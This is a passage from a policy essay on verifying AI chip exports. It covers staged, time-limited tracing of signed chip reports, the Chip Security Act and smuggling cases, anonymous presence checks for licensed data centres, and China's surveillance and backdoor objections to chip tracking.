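| Stage | Reports linked or identified |
|---|---|
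| Link the five reports | 5, without a name |
| Open one of them | 5 |
| Trace 30 days at verifier 1 | 30 |
| Trace 30 days at all four verifiers | 120 |
| Trace the whole year | 1,460 |

The stages need clear conditions, as *Chatrie* shows. The warrant had three steps but said only that police would "attempt to narrow down the list" between them. In a concurring opinion, Justice Jackson noted that the police first asked for more data and account information on all 19 devices. They shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list of nine included three people whose movements led to or from homes, a school or a hospital. An agreement on chips should therefore state what the authority must find at each stage before moving to the next, and how many days and verifiers the next stage covers.

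Operators can plan around fixed limits. If every trace covered 30 days, an operator could leave 31 days between breaches. The authority could add a few random days from the rest of the year, which would expose much less than a full trace.

Widening disclosure in stages also needs a signature scheme that can link reports without opening them and can limit a trace to a time window. If the trapdoor were permanent, the third stage would already expose everything the fourth would, plus every future report.

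Some investigations can begin without linking. The authority already knows the name of a chip it suspects was moved, and investigating the training run requires a total over many chips. For a copied key, a one-day trace is the natural place to start.

### Should every chip be identifiable from the start?

Supporters of stricter export controls might say that this approach starts too late. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that any chip leaving the United States should be tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the Act received the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not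 yet passed.

This view has a strong case when the goal is to find smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald, who studies AI chip policy, is quoted in Transformer describing how a company in a country such as Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. If these chips run approved firmware and report anonymously, the authority may never see a reason to investigate.

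Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. They didn't put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

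Still, an export authority may not need to identify individual chips in every check. Suppose it licenses 250 chips for one data centre and puts them in their own signature group. At an unannounced time, a nearby server sends a timed signal, and each chip replies under a pseudonym that works only for that check. If the server receives 250 different pseudonyms quickly enough, all the chips are nearby. If it receives 240, ten are missing or switched off. This is only a sketch, and the authority would need the missing chips' identities to look for them elsewhere. But honest operators could pass an ordinary check without revealing which chip gave which reply.

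A chip could also identify itself to the export authority but stay anonymous to other verifiers. It would need different keys for each and would have to send the reports separately, because matching arrival times or network addresses could reveal that they came from the same chip. The export authority would get the inventory it wants, while a treaty body would learn only whether the chips were following the treaty's rules.

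China objects to tracking altogether. TRT World reports that the country's top cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. Transformer notes that locating a chip by measuring signal delays requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely). In principle, the chip's reply to a timed signal reveals its identity and approximate location, but doesn't let the sender control the chip or read its data.

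That answers the charge of a backdoor better than it answers a more basic worry about surveillance. Named replies would give the US government, or a company under its jurisdiction, an updated list of another country's chips. Washington would probably object if China demanded the same information about chips in American data centres. China's objection is partly self-interested, because it also benefits from keeping smuggling routes open, but even a country that bought all its chips legally could reasonably share the worry about surveillance.

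Anonymous replies would reduce what the United States learned, but they might not reassure Beijing. A government that suspects NVIDIA of hiding a backdoor has little reason to trust NVIDIA's promise that a signature hides the chip's identity. It would want to inspect the design or put its own sanitiser between the chip and the network.

Other countries may have similar doubts. Transformer warned in 2025 that compulsory tracking could push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei was then far behind in quality and scale. While that gap remains, the United States can probably impose named tracking as a condition of sale. It would have much less power to impose it in a treaty with China, which could refuse to sign.
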